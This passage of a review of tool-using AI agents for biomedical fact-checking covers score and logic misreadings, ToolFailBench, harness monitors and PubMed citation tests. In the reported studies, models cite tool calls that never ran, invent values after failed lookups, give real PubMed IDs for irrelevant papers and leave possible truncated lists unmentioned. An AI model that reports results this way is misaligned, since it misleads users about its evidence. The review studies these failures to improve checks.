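ChIP-Atlas collects experiments that locate where proteins attach to DNA. A program called MACS2 searches the data for peaks, which are stretches of DNA with more signal than chance would explain. Zou and colleagues give the formula for a peak's score:

score = −10 · log₁₀(q)

Here q is the peak's q-value, a measure of statistical significance that takes account of the huge number of places tested. If researchers accept every peak with a q-value of 0.01 or less, they can expect about 1% of those peaks to be false. To recover q from a score, an agent has to reverse the formula:

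q = 10^(−score/10)

For a score of 500, q is 10^(−500/10), or 10⁻⁵⁰, which is overwhelming evidence that the peak is not due to chance. An agent that misread 500 as a confidence score out of 1,000 would rate the evidence for the peak as only moderate.

The mistake matters more for low scores. A score of 50 looks like 5% on a scale to 1,000, but it corresponds to a q-value of 10⁻⁵. ChIP-Atlas uses this value as the cutoff for its least strict set of peaks, so an agent that dismissed peaks scoring near 50 as unreliable would discard strong evidence. Differences between scores are also misleading, because each additional 10 points divides q by 10. A peak scoring 500 therefore has a q-value 10²⁵ times smaller than one scoring 250, rather than half as large.

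The score column sets how dark a peak appears in a genome browser, according to MACS3's *narrowPeak format*, the documentation for a later version of the program. The intended range is 0 to 1,000, but scores can go higher. A high score doesn't mean that the protein binds strongly. A separate column gives fold enrichment, which is how much stronger the signal is than the background. An agent checking whether a protein binds one site more strongly than another should start with that column. Oki, Ohta and colleagues (2018) caution in *ChIP‐Atlas* that even a strong peak near a gene doesn't establish that the protein controls that gene.

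Looking up the definition might not have helped the agent, because published descriptions of the score differ. Oki and colleagues define it as −log₁₀(q), without the factor of 10, so a score of 500 would mean a q-value of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A page for displaying the same data at FANTOM, a Japanese genomics project, describes it as −log₁₀ of the p-value, which is not corrected for the number of places tested. The formula from Zou and colleagues matches the MACS3 documentation.

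Singh and colleagues count this case as a misreading by the agent, since the ChIP-Atlas documentation defines the score. But they counted it as an API failure when Expression Atlas returned numbers without a unit. The cases are similar, because a plain file of peaks contains the scores without the formula. A wrapper could prevent the mistake by converting each score to a q-value or including the formula in its reply.

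### When a KEGG module is complete

The agent's other clear misreading concerned logic. A KEGG module is a set of genes that together perform a function, such as one part of a metabolic pathway. Its definition is an expression made of K numbers, which are codes for groups of genes with the same function. KEGG gives these rules for reading the expression:

- A space or a plus sign means AND. A space connects steps of a pathway, and a plus sign connects parts of a molecular complex.
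- A comma means OR, and separates alternatives.
- A minus sign marks an optional part of a complex.

The module is complete in an organism if every block joined by AND is present. KEGG's *M00010*, which covers three steps of the citrate cycle, makes a small example. Its definition is:

(K01647,K05942,K01659) (K01681,K27802,K01682) (K00031,K00030)

With the operators written out, this becomes:

complete = (K01647 OR K05942 OR K01659) AND (K01681 OR K27802 OR K01682) AND (K00031 OR K00030)

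The first block covers enzymes that make citrate, the second those that turn it into isocitrate, and the third those that turn isocitrate into 2-oxoglutarate. An organism needs at least one code from each block, and there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to choose exactly one from each. *microbetag*, a program for studying microbial communities, treats a module as complete only if a genome contains all the codes in at least one of these combinations.

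The number of codes present is therefore a poor guide to completeness, as two invented genomes show:

| Genome | Makes citrate | Makes isocitrate | Makes 2-oxoglutarate | Codes present | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | K01647 | K01681 | K00031 | 3 of 8 | Yes |
| B | K01647, K05942, K01659 | K01681, K27802, K01682 | None | 6 of 8 | No |

In the audit, the agent correctly read the commas as OR, but then concluded that a missing K number within a block never makes the module incomplete. This is true only if the genome has another K number from that block. Genome A has only K00031 for the last step, so losing it would make the module incomplete unless the genome also had K00030. An agent that followed the faulty rule could accept a false claim that an organism has the whole pathway.

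KEGG has a program that applies the rule, but it is one of the online tools missing from the API, so the agent had to work out the logic itself. Singh and colleagues classify the mistake as the agent's, but the gap in the API made it possible. A wrapper could avoid the problem with a short piece of code that evaluates the expression and returns "complete" or "incomplete", along with any missing blocks.

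### How often is the agent at fault?

At most 11 of the 91 failures started with the agent, and they occurred in six of the 15 resources. One of these failures came from a wrong search term rather than a misreading. The agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register of trials, for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of "FDAAA 801" and found nothing.

The low number is weak evidence that agents read databases well. The audit looked for suspected faults mainly by comparing documents and interfaces, which works well for finding missing fields but poorly for predicting how a model will misunderstand a value. Most queries also concerned a single resource and supplied the exact inputs. Singh and colleagues expect longer tasks with several tools to reveal more cases where the agent can't use the output.

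Using only one small model also limits the findings. A stronger model would probably misread fewer scores and definitions, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain why the audit found so few of these mistakes. But a stronger model might notice a gap and query the API directly, which would prevent some of the failures that started in the wrapper. The audit can't show how often this would happen.

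The classification also hides part of the agent's role, because it assigns each failure a single starting point. If an API cuts a list short and the agent calls the list complete, the case counts as an API failure, even though the agent added the false claim. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally told the user about loud failures but often didn't mention possible silent ones, such as a shortened list. They didn't report the number of omissions, so the audit doesn't show how often silent amplification occurs.

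Dip and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong, then asking for counts. Seven models with downloadable weights reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, and three versions of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 did so in 57.8%. With correct documentation, the two groups gave the right count in 92.1% and 100% of runs, respectively. The fault therefore started outside the agent, as most did in the ToolUniverse audit, but the choice of model affected how often it led to a wrong answer.

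### Would disclosing the limits help?

Singh and colleagues make several proposals for the people who build and run these systems:

- Tools and wrappers should disclose their limits in machine-readable form. These include missing functions, unsupported parameters, ranking rules and differences from the website.
- The system should alert the agent and the user when a call reaches a known limit, and the warning should stay with the result until the final answer.
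- Developers should test automatically whether fields, qualifiers and sources reach the agent intact. They should do this when they install a tool and at regular intervals afterwards, because databases and APIs change.
- Someone should monitor the whole collection of tools, since a fault in one can affect results from others.
- Evaluations should measure contextual reliability, which is how well the information, qualifiers, sources, scope and meaning needed for a conclusion survive from the database to the answer. The usual measure, whether the call succeeded, would miss most of this.

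The audit didn't test any of these proposals and offers no formula for contextual reliability. Separate tests by Li and colleagues, who sent deliberately faulty values to commercial APIs, support the idea of machine-readable limits. When the schema defined the permitted values, all 111 faulty requests that the server couldn't interpret produced an error. When only the written description mentioned a restriction, 44 of 61 failed silently.

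They also tested 12 models on a parameter for a person's department. Its description gave only one of the accepted terms, as an example. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, the models did so in none of 89 attempts. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the APIs, but this result doesn't depend on a comparison with its competitors.

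Warnings about a particular result are much less effective. In another experiment, Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records in an invented catalogue while the server silently ignored filters or introduced similar faults. Their software detected these faults by running extra queries to check that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. In the NCBI Gene search, for example, 1,567 matching records and 36,318 others should add up to 37,885. If the server ignored the filter both times, each query would return 37,885, and the sum would be double the total.

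The researchers then compared ways of using this evidence with the seven downloadable models:

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% |
| The agent could say that it couldn't determine the count, and received a warning | 18.2% | 5.0% |
| The harness withheld the suspect count | 1.7% | 2.4% |

When models received a warning but no explicit permission to decline, 70.1% of their answers were wrong. Only 40% of those wrong answers mentioned the warning, so most would not have alerted the user to the problem. Permission to decline helped some models more than others, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the count worked for every model, though it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. That is usually an improvement for a fact check, because the user knows the question is still open.

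Rejecting a bad request before it runs can produce more correct answers. In the test with nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues had the harness check each request against the API's published list of parameters. Wrong answers from the downloadable models fell from 89.8% to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The method is weaker for databases that put filters inside the search text, because checking against the list can't catch mistakes in those filters. Even with the researchers' full set of checks, 57% of answers from NCBI Gene, 51% from Europe PMC and 40% from UniProt were still wrong.

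None of these checks would detect the field missing from ClinVar's wrapper, because the request was valid and no filter failed. Developers can find such gaps by comparing the fields in the API's raw reply with those the wrapper returns. A wrapper can't always pass on every field, because some replies would be too much for the model to handle, but it could include a short list of the fields it left out. An agent asked whether laboratories disagree about a variant could then see that a relevant field was missing and request it.

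## When does an agent skip the lookup or ignore its result?

A complete, clearly labelled record helps only if the agent requests it and uses it. Suppose a user asks for the chromosome of the human gene LMP10, which NCBI's record gives as 16. The agent can fail in three ways:

- It skips the lookup and answers from memory.
- It opens the record but ignores it and names another chromosome.
- It opens the record and correctly reports chromosome 16, but adds an invented detail, such as a disease that the record doesn't mention.

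An agent can also call a tool when none is needed, for instance to explain what a chromosome is. A score for the final answer does not distinguish these behaviours. For example, two agents that both wrongly answer "8" score zero, even though one never searched and the other searched but didn't use what it found.

### How ToolFailBench separates the failures

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests models on 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, and each has a simulated tool reply that contradicts the value a model would plausibly guess, so the final answer shows whether the model used the reply. The other 250 are controls that ask for common knowledge, which a model should supply without a tool.

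In each test, the model first receives the question and nine tools, and decides whether to call one. The software then returns a prepared reply, and the model must answer without making another call. The finance instructions explicitly tell the model to report the tool's value even if it contradicts what the model remembers.

A fixed rule and two model judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label every trace, which is a log of the question, the tool calls and their replies, and the answer. The majority label counts, and if all three disagree, the rule's label stands.

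### One trace and its label

The judges' instructions mention a stock-price tool that returns $247.83 when a model's training data suggests about $180. In a trace constructed with these numbers to show how the labels work, the user asks for a company's share price, and the model calls the right tool with the right company code. The tool returns $247.83, but the model answers that the price is $180.

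The rule looks for the returned value in the answer, doesn't find it, and labels the trace "result ignored". The GLM judge looks for evidence in the trace and finds that the answer contradicts the reply, so it should choose the same label. The Qwen judge asks three questions in order:

1. Did the model call the expected tool? It did.
2. Does the answer contain specific data that the tool didn't return? If so, the label is "output fabricated".
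3. Does the answer reflect the returned values? If not, the label is "result ignored".

The second question causes a problem here because the tool didn't return $180 either. The Qwen judge could stop at that question and choose "output fabricated", although the other two graders would outvote it. Because the two labels overlap, their combined rate is more reliable than the separate rate for each.

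Small changes to the trace would change the label:

| Call | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | Tool skipped |
| Right tool | $180 | Result ignored |
| Right tool | $247.83, with an invented analysts' target of $300 | Output fabricated |
| Right tool | $247.83 | Correct |

The rule would reject an answer of "about $248" because it lacks the exact figure, but the two judges could accept it because they are instructed to allow reasonable rounding. Across the benchmark, the judges overruled the rule on 8.4% of the labels.

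### Skipped calls were the main failure

Grok-4.3 had the highest clean tool-use rate, at 86.33%. This rate is the share of the 750 questions on which a model called the right tool and used the result faithfully. The next two models were close enough that sampling error could explain most of the difference. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Clean tool use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Needless calls on controls |
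|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

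In all 17 models other than the two Llamas, skipped calls were more than twice as common as ignored and fabricated results combined. Developers of a fact-checking agent would therefore gain most by making sure the agent does the lookup. However, only some of the cases labeled "tool skipped" are decisions to rely on memory. The label also covers refusals, calls that the model wrote as ordinary text and the software never executed, and, in the judges' instructions, calls to the wrong tool.

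The two Llama models called tools on most of the controls, which are questions that need no tool. Any tool call on a control counts as a failure, even if the model's answer is correct. Llama-3.1-70B had a control accuracy of 8.91%, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, had 98.00%, so size alone doesn't ensure that a model calls tools only when needed. Llama-3.1-70B made a valid call on about 76% of the questions that needed one and about 78% of those that didn't, so its calls had almost nothing to do with whether a tool was needed.

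The rate at which models ignored results varied by subject. Among the 17 other models, the median was 12.24% in finance, or roughly 18 questions in 150, and 0.68% in cybersecurity, or roughly one in 150. Soni shows the median for medicine, the subject closest to biology, only on a chart, where it is below the median for finance. The rate may be high in finance because models have strong expectations about share prices and company values.

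Part of the gap may come from the grading. These medians use the fixed rule alone, which can reject a correct number because of its format, and the three graders agreed least in finance. Their agreement was 0.51 in finance, 0.67 in medicine and 0.71 in cybersecurity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Answers that cite a call that never ran

Soni left two small models out of the main ranking because they never made a valid tool call. The models still cited a tool as their source and gave plausible values. A phrase such as "according to NCBI Gene" is therefore no evidence that the agent opened a record there.

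The harness can cause an agent to skip a lookup or ignore its result as much as the model can. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Models reported a tool's result when no call had run in between 0% of runs (GPT-4o) and 42.5% (an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1). These figures are minimums because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

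In 469 runs with the commercial models, the harness executed no tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote a call and its final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. GeneGPT's software prevents this by pausing the model as soon as it writes a call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

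Lenient grading can hide skipped or ignored lookups. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 tasks when the grader looked for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked which calls had run and whether the values in the answer came from them. Word matching can give credit to invented answers, because a made-up weather report for Mumbai still contains the word "Mumbai".

Models also invent values when a call runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, put 688 questions about fictional company records to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made every tool reply unusable. The model gave a misleading answer 14.1% of the time, almost always by stating a value that the reply couldn't support. This never happened when the reply was marked as an error. When the reply was marked "ok" but contained "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3%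 of answers were misleading, including some that passed on that text as the answer.

One added instruction nearly eliminated misleading answers, reducing them to 0.87%. It required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The harness can also detect a failed lookup with a simple text search for this line.

### When a record contradicts the model's memory

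A model's answer depends on both the text in its context and patterns learned in training. When a tool returns a value that contradicts a strongly learned one, the model may give either one. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) defines a tool-memory conflict as a question that a model answers one way from memory and another way with tools. Memory bias is the error of keeping the remembered answer when the tool-based one is correct, and tool bias is the reverse.

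An agent's remembered answer is sometimes right when its tool-based answer is wrong. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, GPT-4o's remembered and tool-based answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was correct on 7.2% of all questions, only the remembered one on 2.7%, and the two conflicted with neither correct on 4.2%. Always choosing the tool-based answer would therefore have given the correct answer in about half of the conflicts. One reason tool-based answers can be wrong is that the model may send a working tool the wrong request.

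The weight that a surprising record deserves can be estimated. Let m be the probability that the model's memory is right and t the probability that the lookup produces the right value. If errors in the two are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the lookup are:

t(1 − m) : m(1 − t)

In tests by Pericharla and colleagues, GPT-4o recalled 35.6% of Gene Ontology codes and 95.3% of gene symbols. If a lookup is right 99% of the time, the odds favour it over memory by about 180 to 1 for the codes and 5 to 1 for the symbols. If the agent often opens the wrong species' record and the lookup is right only 90% of the time, the odds still favour the lookup by 16 to 1 for the codes, but they favour memory by about 2 to 1 for the symbols.

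An agent should almost never trust its memory of an arbitrary code over a record. When a record contradicts a well-known fact, the agent should check the organism and identifier before accepting or rejecting the value.

Small models mostly accept what a tool returns. In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct reply in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong. They usually followed false replies too. Training them to be more sceptical can make them ignore correct replies more often. After one form of training, a Mistral model kept a correct remembered answer despite a false reply in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but it followed correct replies in only 57.9% of cases, down from 86.0%.

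### What single-turn tests with simulated results miss

ToolFailBench doesn't let the model investigate a surprising value. A deployed agent could repeat the query, check a second database or report the disagreement. It could also fail in ways that a single question can't reveal, such as ending a PubMed search too early or losing a correct value several steps later.

The benchmark also uses deliberately unexpected simulated values, which makes ignored results easy to detect. But for well-known facts, most real records match what a model remembers, so the benchmark's rates don't predict how often users would receive a wrong value. The benchmark also gives the same label to a model that rejects a simulated price as implausible and a model that overlooks the reply, though a user might welcome a warning from the model that the price looks implausible.

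Simulating the tools may have less effect on whether a model calls them at all. Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools. The models gave confident answers without a successful call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In longer tasks, agents can reach correct verdicts through poor investigations. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* has agents investigate 750 cases based on real hospital records and choose among "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate". The best of 16 systems reached 76.1% accuracy. When a correct verdict counted only if the agent had avoided shortcuts that clinicians had prohibited, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the systems' ranking changed.

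### A rule that makes the agent check

If an agent answers without making a needed lookup, the harness can run the lookup and ask the agent to answer again. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B with small artificial tables. In one puzzle, a candidate qualifies only if all three of its fields are "YES". Lucas has "YES" in all three, while Emma has it in two and her third field is marked "NOT_SUPPLIED". The instructions explain that this means unknown, not false, and the model may make one call to find the missing value.

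The model wrote in its reasoning that Emma would also qualify if the missing value were "YES". Instead of making the call, it excluded her because the value was unconfirmed and declared Lucas the only qualifying candidate. It made this kind of unsupported claim in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%).

Bronder then returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims had occurred and supplied one of three replies:

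| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | The model withdrew all 33 claims |
| Evidence for the claim | The model kept all 33 claims |
| A reply of the same form without the missing value | The model kept all 33 claims |

Once the model had the evidence, it could use it correctly. An extra turn without new information changed nothing, which suggests a harness should fetch the record instead of asking the agent to think again.

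In an earlier experiment with 64 cases, Bronder automated the check. The software tries every permitted value for the missing field. If different values lead to different correct answers, the evidence is necessary. If the model has given a definite answer without that necessary evidence, the software makes the call and passes on the result. The software can apply this rule without being given the correct answer.

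The model had obtained the evidence itself in 41 of the 64 cases and had given no definite answer in two. The rule added a call in each of the other 21. With the evidence from those calls, the model corrected all ten claims that were wrong and kept the 11 that had been right by luck. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and answers with adequate support rose from 43 to 64.

These clean results come from a narrow test, in which each table had one clearly marked gap and the added call always returned the missing value. The failure also depended heavily on the set-up and on chance. It occurred in a third of the 64 cases but only 6.4% of the later 512. Of the 31 puzzles that produced it in the later experiment, 29 did so on only one of two tries. Gemma 4, tested twice on each of the same 256 puzzles with its own prompt format, made the call in all 512 responses, so it had no failures to correct.

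A database agent rarely has such a clearly marked gap, but its harness could apply a simpler version of the rule. If the agent gives a verdict on LMP10's chromosome and the log contains no record for the human gene, the harness can fetch one and prompt the agent for a new verdict. This would catch a skipped lookup, but to catch an ignored result, the harness would also have to compare the value in the answer with the record.

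Such comparisons can flag correct answers by mistake. A monitor that Gurram tested withheld an answer if calls had failed repeatedly or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers to tasks whose results could be verified. The model had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly in a separate run without the monitor, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had withheld answers at random. One fault was that it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values. Comparing a named field, such as the chromosome, in the answer and the tool result would avoid this mistake.

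### The cost of forcing a check

Bronder's rule added about two calls for each error it corrected. If unsupported answers are right with probability a and every check works perfectly, correcting one error takes 1/(1 − a) checks on average. With GPT-4o's recall, that is about 1.6 checks for Gene Ontology codes and 21 for gene symbols. At NCBI's basic limit of three requests a second, 21 lookups of two calls each would take about 14 seconds, plus the time the model needs to read the replies.

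Forced checks can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that access to tools lowered accuracy by 3.29% to 14.48% on questions that models could answer from memory. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that when checking and repair are both unreliable, repeating them can damage a correct plan. Bronder found no such harm in 32 cases where the table already contained enough information. But the software was designed to supply redundant evidence in 30 of them, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would cause needless calls in ordinary use.

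Telling a model to make fewer tool calls is a poor way to save money. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), instructions that discouraged unnecessary calls substantially reduced accuracy on hard tasks for each call they saved. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model needs a tool worked better. It reduced unnecessary calls while preserving accuracy on hard tasks.

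An agent that checks facts has less reason to skip lookups than a general assistant, because a lookup gives the user a record to inspect even when it doesn't change the answer. A sensible rule would require a lookup for every specific value, such as an identifier, position or date, and let the agent explain general concepts without one.

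## Does searching the literature improve verdicts on biomedical claims?

No single database record settles a claim such as "rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", so an agent has to find and weigh studies that tested it. In tests published in 2026, models often reached better verdicts when they searched the literature, but with a single crude search, a model sometimes did no better than it did from memory.

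### SciFact and its three verdicts

Several of these tests use SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims that Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fact or Fiction*. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences in which scientists cite other papers, without seeing the cited abstracts, and an expert wrote opposite versions of some claims. Other annotators then read the cited abstracts and judged whether they supported the claim (556 claims), contradicted it (337) or didn't give enough information (516).

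The third verdict means only that the cited abstract doesn't settle the claim, although another paper might. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) searched 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 of the claims. Of the 81 claims with evidence from at least two abstracts, 16 had evidence both for and against them. The conflict often arose because a study covered a narrower case than the claim. For example, one abstract reports that women with gynecological cancer survive longer at teaching hospitals, which supports only part of the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care.

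Some labels are also open to dispute. The checking agent in *DeepFact* (2026) disagreed with 29 of 188 SciFact labels, though the agent was presumably wrong in some of those cases.

### Retrieval errors and reasoning errors

Testers can give an agent the evidence directly to separate retrieval errors, where it never saw the relevant paper, from reasoning errors, where it misjudged a paper it saw. Laurent and colleagues did this with DNA sequences. With SciFact, testers would give the model the reference papers, which are the ones the annotators read. The original SciFact system had an F1 of 74.7 out of 100 when it received the right abstracts, but 47.4 when it had to find them among 5,183 abstracts.

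Wadden and colleagues give examples of the system's reasoning errors. In one, the claim was that a protein called MVP makes tumors less aggressive, but the abstract reported that removing MVP inhibited tumor progression. To recognize the contradiction, the system had to infer that MVP itself helps tumors progress.

Small models still make reasoning errors. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the five most relevant sentences from the source of each of 2,035 claims. The average F1 across the three verdicts was 0.79 for Qwen3, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 and 0.64 for Mistral. Requiring a second, older type of model to agree before accepting "supported" or "contradicted" lowered all three scores, because the second model often overruled a correct verdict.

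### Four conditions with the same claims

Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, used this approach to test agents that search the live PubMed database. The test had 100 randomly chosen SciFact claims and two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model judged every claim in four conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model answered from memory.
- **One fixed search:** software removed common words from the claim, sent the rest to PubMed and gave the model the top five abstracts.
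- **Own searches:** the model wrote its own queries and could make up to four searches, each returning up to five papers.
- **Reference papers supplied:** the model received the abstracts that SciFact's annotators had read.

The table gives each model's accuracy with its 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the share of the 64 supported or contradicted claims for which the search found a reference paper.

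| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Reference paper found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 55% (45–64) | 59% (49–69) | No search |
| One fixed search | 53% (44–63) | 49% (39–59) | 6% with both models |
| Own searches | 62% (52–71) | 62% (52–71) | 19% and 20% |
| Reference papers supplied | 86% (79–92) | 79% (71–87) | No search |

Saqlain tested the differences between conditions by counting the claims that the model judged correctly in only one of the two. Gemini 3.1 judged 24 claims correctly only with its own searches and 15 only with the fixed search. If the two conditions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time (p = 0.20). With Gemini 3.5, the split was 29 to 16 (p = 0.07). The models' own searches were also not significantly better than closed-book answers (p = 0.17 and 0.65). Both models did significantly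 better when given the reference papers than when they searched for themselves, by 29 claims to 5 with Gemini 3.1 and 26 to 9 with Gemini 3.5.

### Why a whole claim makes a poor query

PubMed normally looks for papers that match every term in a query. A search for "rapamycin slows aging fruit flies" could therefore miss an abstract with the phrase "produces life span extension" about rapamycin in *Drosophila*, because the word "slows" is missing. If no paper matched every term, Saqlain's software accepted papers that matched any of them, which can bring in unrelated papers.

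The fixed search found a reference paper for only 4 of the 64 claims, and both models judged those 4 correctly. With mostly irrelevant abstracts to read, the models answered "not enough information" for 59% and 70% of the claims, although only 36% had that label.

When the models wrote their own queries, they used a few key terms, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure". This query names the substance and the outcome but not the direction of the effect, so it can find papers that support the claim or contradict it. The models could also correct spelling mistakes in a claim. Their queries found three times as many reference papers as the fixed search, but still missed about four in five.

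Despite this, the models averaged only 1.42 and 1.70 of the four searches allowed per claim, and stopped after one search on 71% and 55% of claims. They often gave a verdict before finding the reference paper. When they never saw it, they still correctly judged about 75% of the supported or contradicted claims, using other papers or memory.

### Which verdicts did searching improve?

Saqlain concludes that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck. The table makes this less certain by showing the number of correct verdicts for each type of claim, calculated from the published percentages.

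| Condition | Gemini 3.1: supported or contradicted (of 64) | Gemini 3.1: not enough information (of 36) | Gemini 3.5: supported or contradicted (of 64) | Gemini 3.5: not enough information (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53 | 2 | 53 | 6 |
| One fixed search | 27 | 26 | 20 | 29 |
| Own searches | 50 | 12 | 47 | 15 |
| Reference papers supplied | 58 | 28 | 48 | 31 |

Letting the models run their own searches improved their verdicts only on "not enough information" claims. On the other claims, the models did slightly better without searching. The cited papers, or SciFact itself, may have been in their training data.

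Supplying the reference papers added 24 correct verdicts for Gemini 3.1 and 17 for Gemini 3.5. For each model, 16 of the added verdicts were on "not enough information" claims. A model that receives only the cited abstract can give that verdict when the abstract doesn't settle the claim. An agent that searches all of PubMed may find another paper that does settle it, and a verdict based on that paper counts as wrong under SciFact's labels. Part of the gap therefore comes from how SciFact defines its labels, and better retrieval might improve real verdicts by less than 17 to 24 points. The sample was also small, and larger models might behave differently.

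### Real PubMed IDs for irrelevant papers

Saqlain also checked the papers that the models cited. In the closed-book condition, the two models gave 335 PubMed IDs, of which 327 (98%) belonged to real papers. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether each of these papers studied the specific subject and relationship in the claim, and rated only 3 as relevant. For example, one model cited a paper on eyeglasses for children for a claim about molecules that regulate inflammation.

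Checking that a PubMed ID exists catches few of these errors. The IDs are plain numbers and PubMed has tens of millions of records, so many invented IDs will belong to some paper. The verdicts were often right, so a user could easily take a correct verdict with a working ID as proof that the model had consulted the evidence.

When the models searched for themselves, the judge rated 67% of their citations as relevant (269 of 399). They almost never cited a paper that their searches hadn't returned. In a control test, the judge recognised 21 of 25 reference papers and rejected all 25 mismatched ones, so the true share of relevant citations may be somewhat higher.

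A relevant paper can contradict the claim it is cited for, even if the citation's title, authors and ID are all correct. Checking for support therefore requires comparing the claim with the paper's text. *VerifAI* (2026) describes a search engine for biomedical questions that does this automatically. It fetches the abstract using the cited PubMed ID, then classifies it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or giving no evidence.

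### BioCheck Agent

In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) trained a model to search and cite better. Their BioCheck Agent can search PubMed up to five times and receives the titles and abstracts of up to five papers each time. It writes a report with quotations for and against the claim, the PubMed ID of each source, a summary and a verdict.

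The evaluation used SciFact and HealthFC, a set of health claims taken from published fact-checking articles. It excluded all claims labelled "not enough information".

| Model and method | SciFact accuracy | HealthFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, BioCheck Agent | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no search | 59.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BioCheck Agent before training | 80.1% | 70.3% |
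| Qwen3.5-4B, BioCheck Agent after training | 90.1% | 77.4% |

Search improved accuracy by 12 to 21 points even before training, whereas Saqlain's models gained nothing from it on similar claims. One likely reason for the difference is that models in this test could still answer "not enough information", which was always wrong. Without search, GPT-5.2's average precision on SciFact was 84%, far above its accuracy, so it probably gave that answer for many claims. The closed-book Gemini models, by contrast, gave a definite verdict on nearly every claim. Search may therefore have helped GPT-5.2 partly by providing enough evidence for it to give a definite verdict.

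Search also helped when an agent used Google instead of PubMed. An agent using GPT-5.2 and Google Search scored 82.7% on SciFact and 74.0% on HealthFC, slightly above BioCheck Agent with the same model. Google may have had an advantage on HealthFC because it could find the original fact-checking articles.

For the training, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score of each one. The score for a report was:

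R = R_outcome + 0.5 · R_search + R_evidence − R_hallucination

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_search is the share of queries that combine terms with AND or OR. R_evidence rewards sources that clearly support or contradict the claim, and R_hallucination is the share of cited evidence with an invented ID or quotation.

When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it scored 89.0% on SciFact, almost as high as with the full score, which also rewarded good evidence. The full score raised HealthFC accuracy from 72.2% to 77.4%, so rewarding good evidence seems to have helped the model judge new kinds of claim. The full score also reduced the rate of invented evidence on SciFact by 19.6 percentage points. Training used about 500 SciFact claims, so the HealthFC result is the better guide to how the agent would do elsewhere.

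### Claims that depend on many papers

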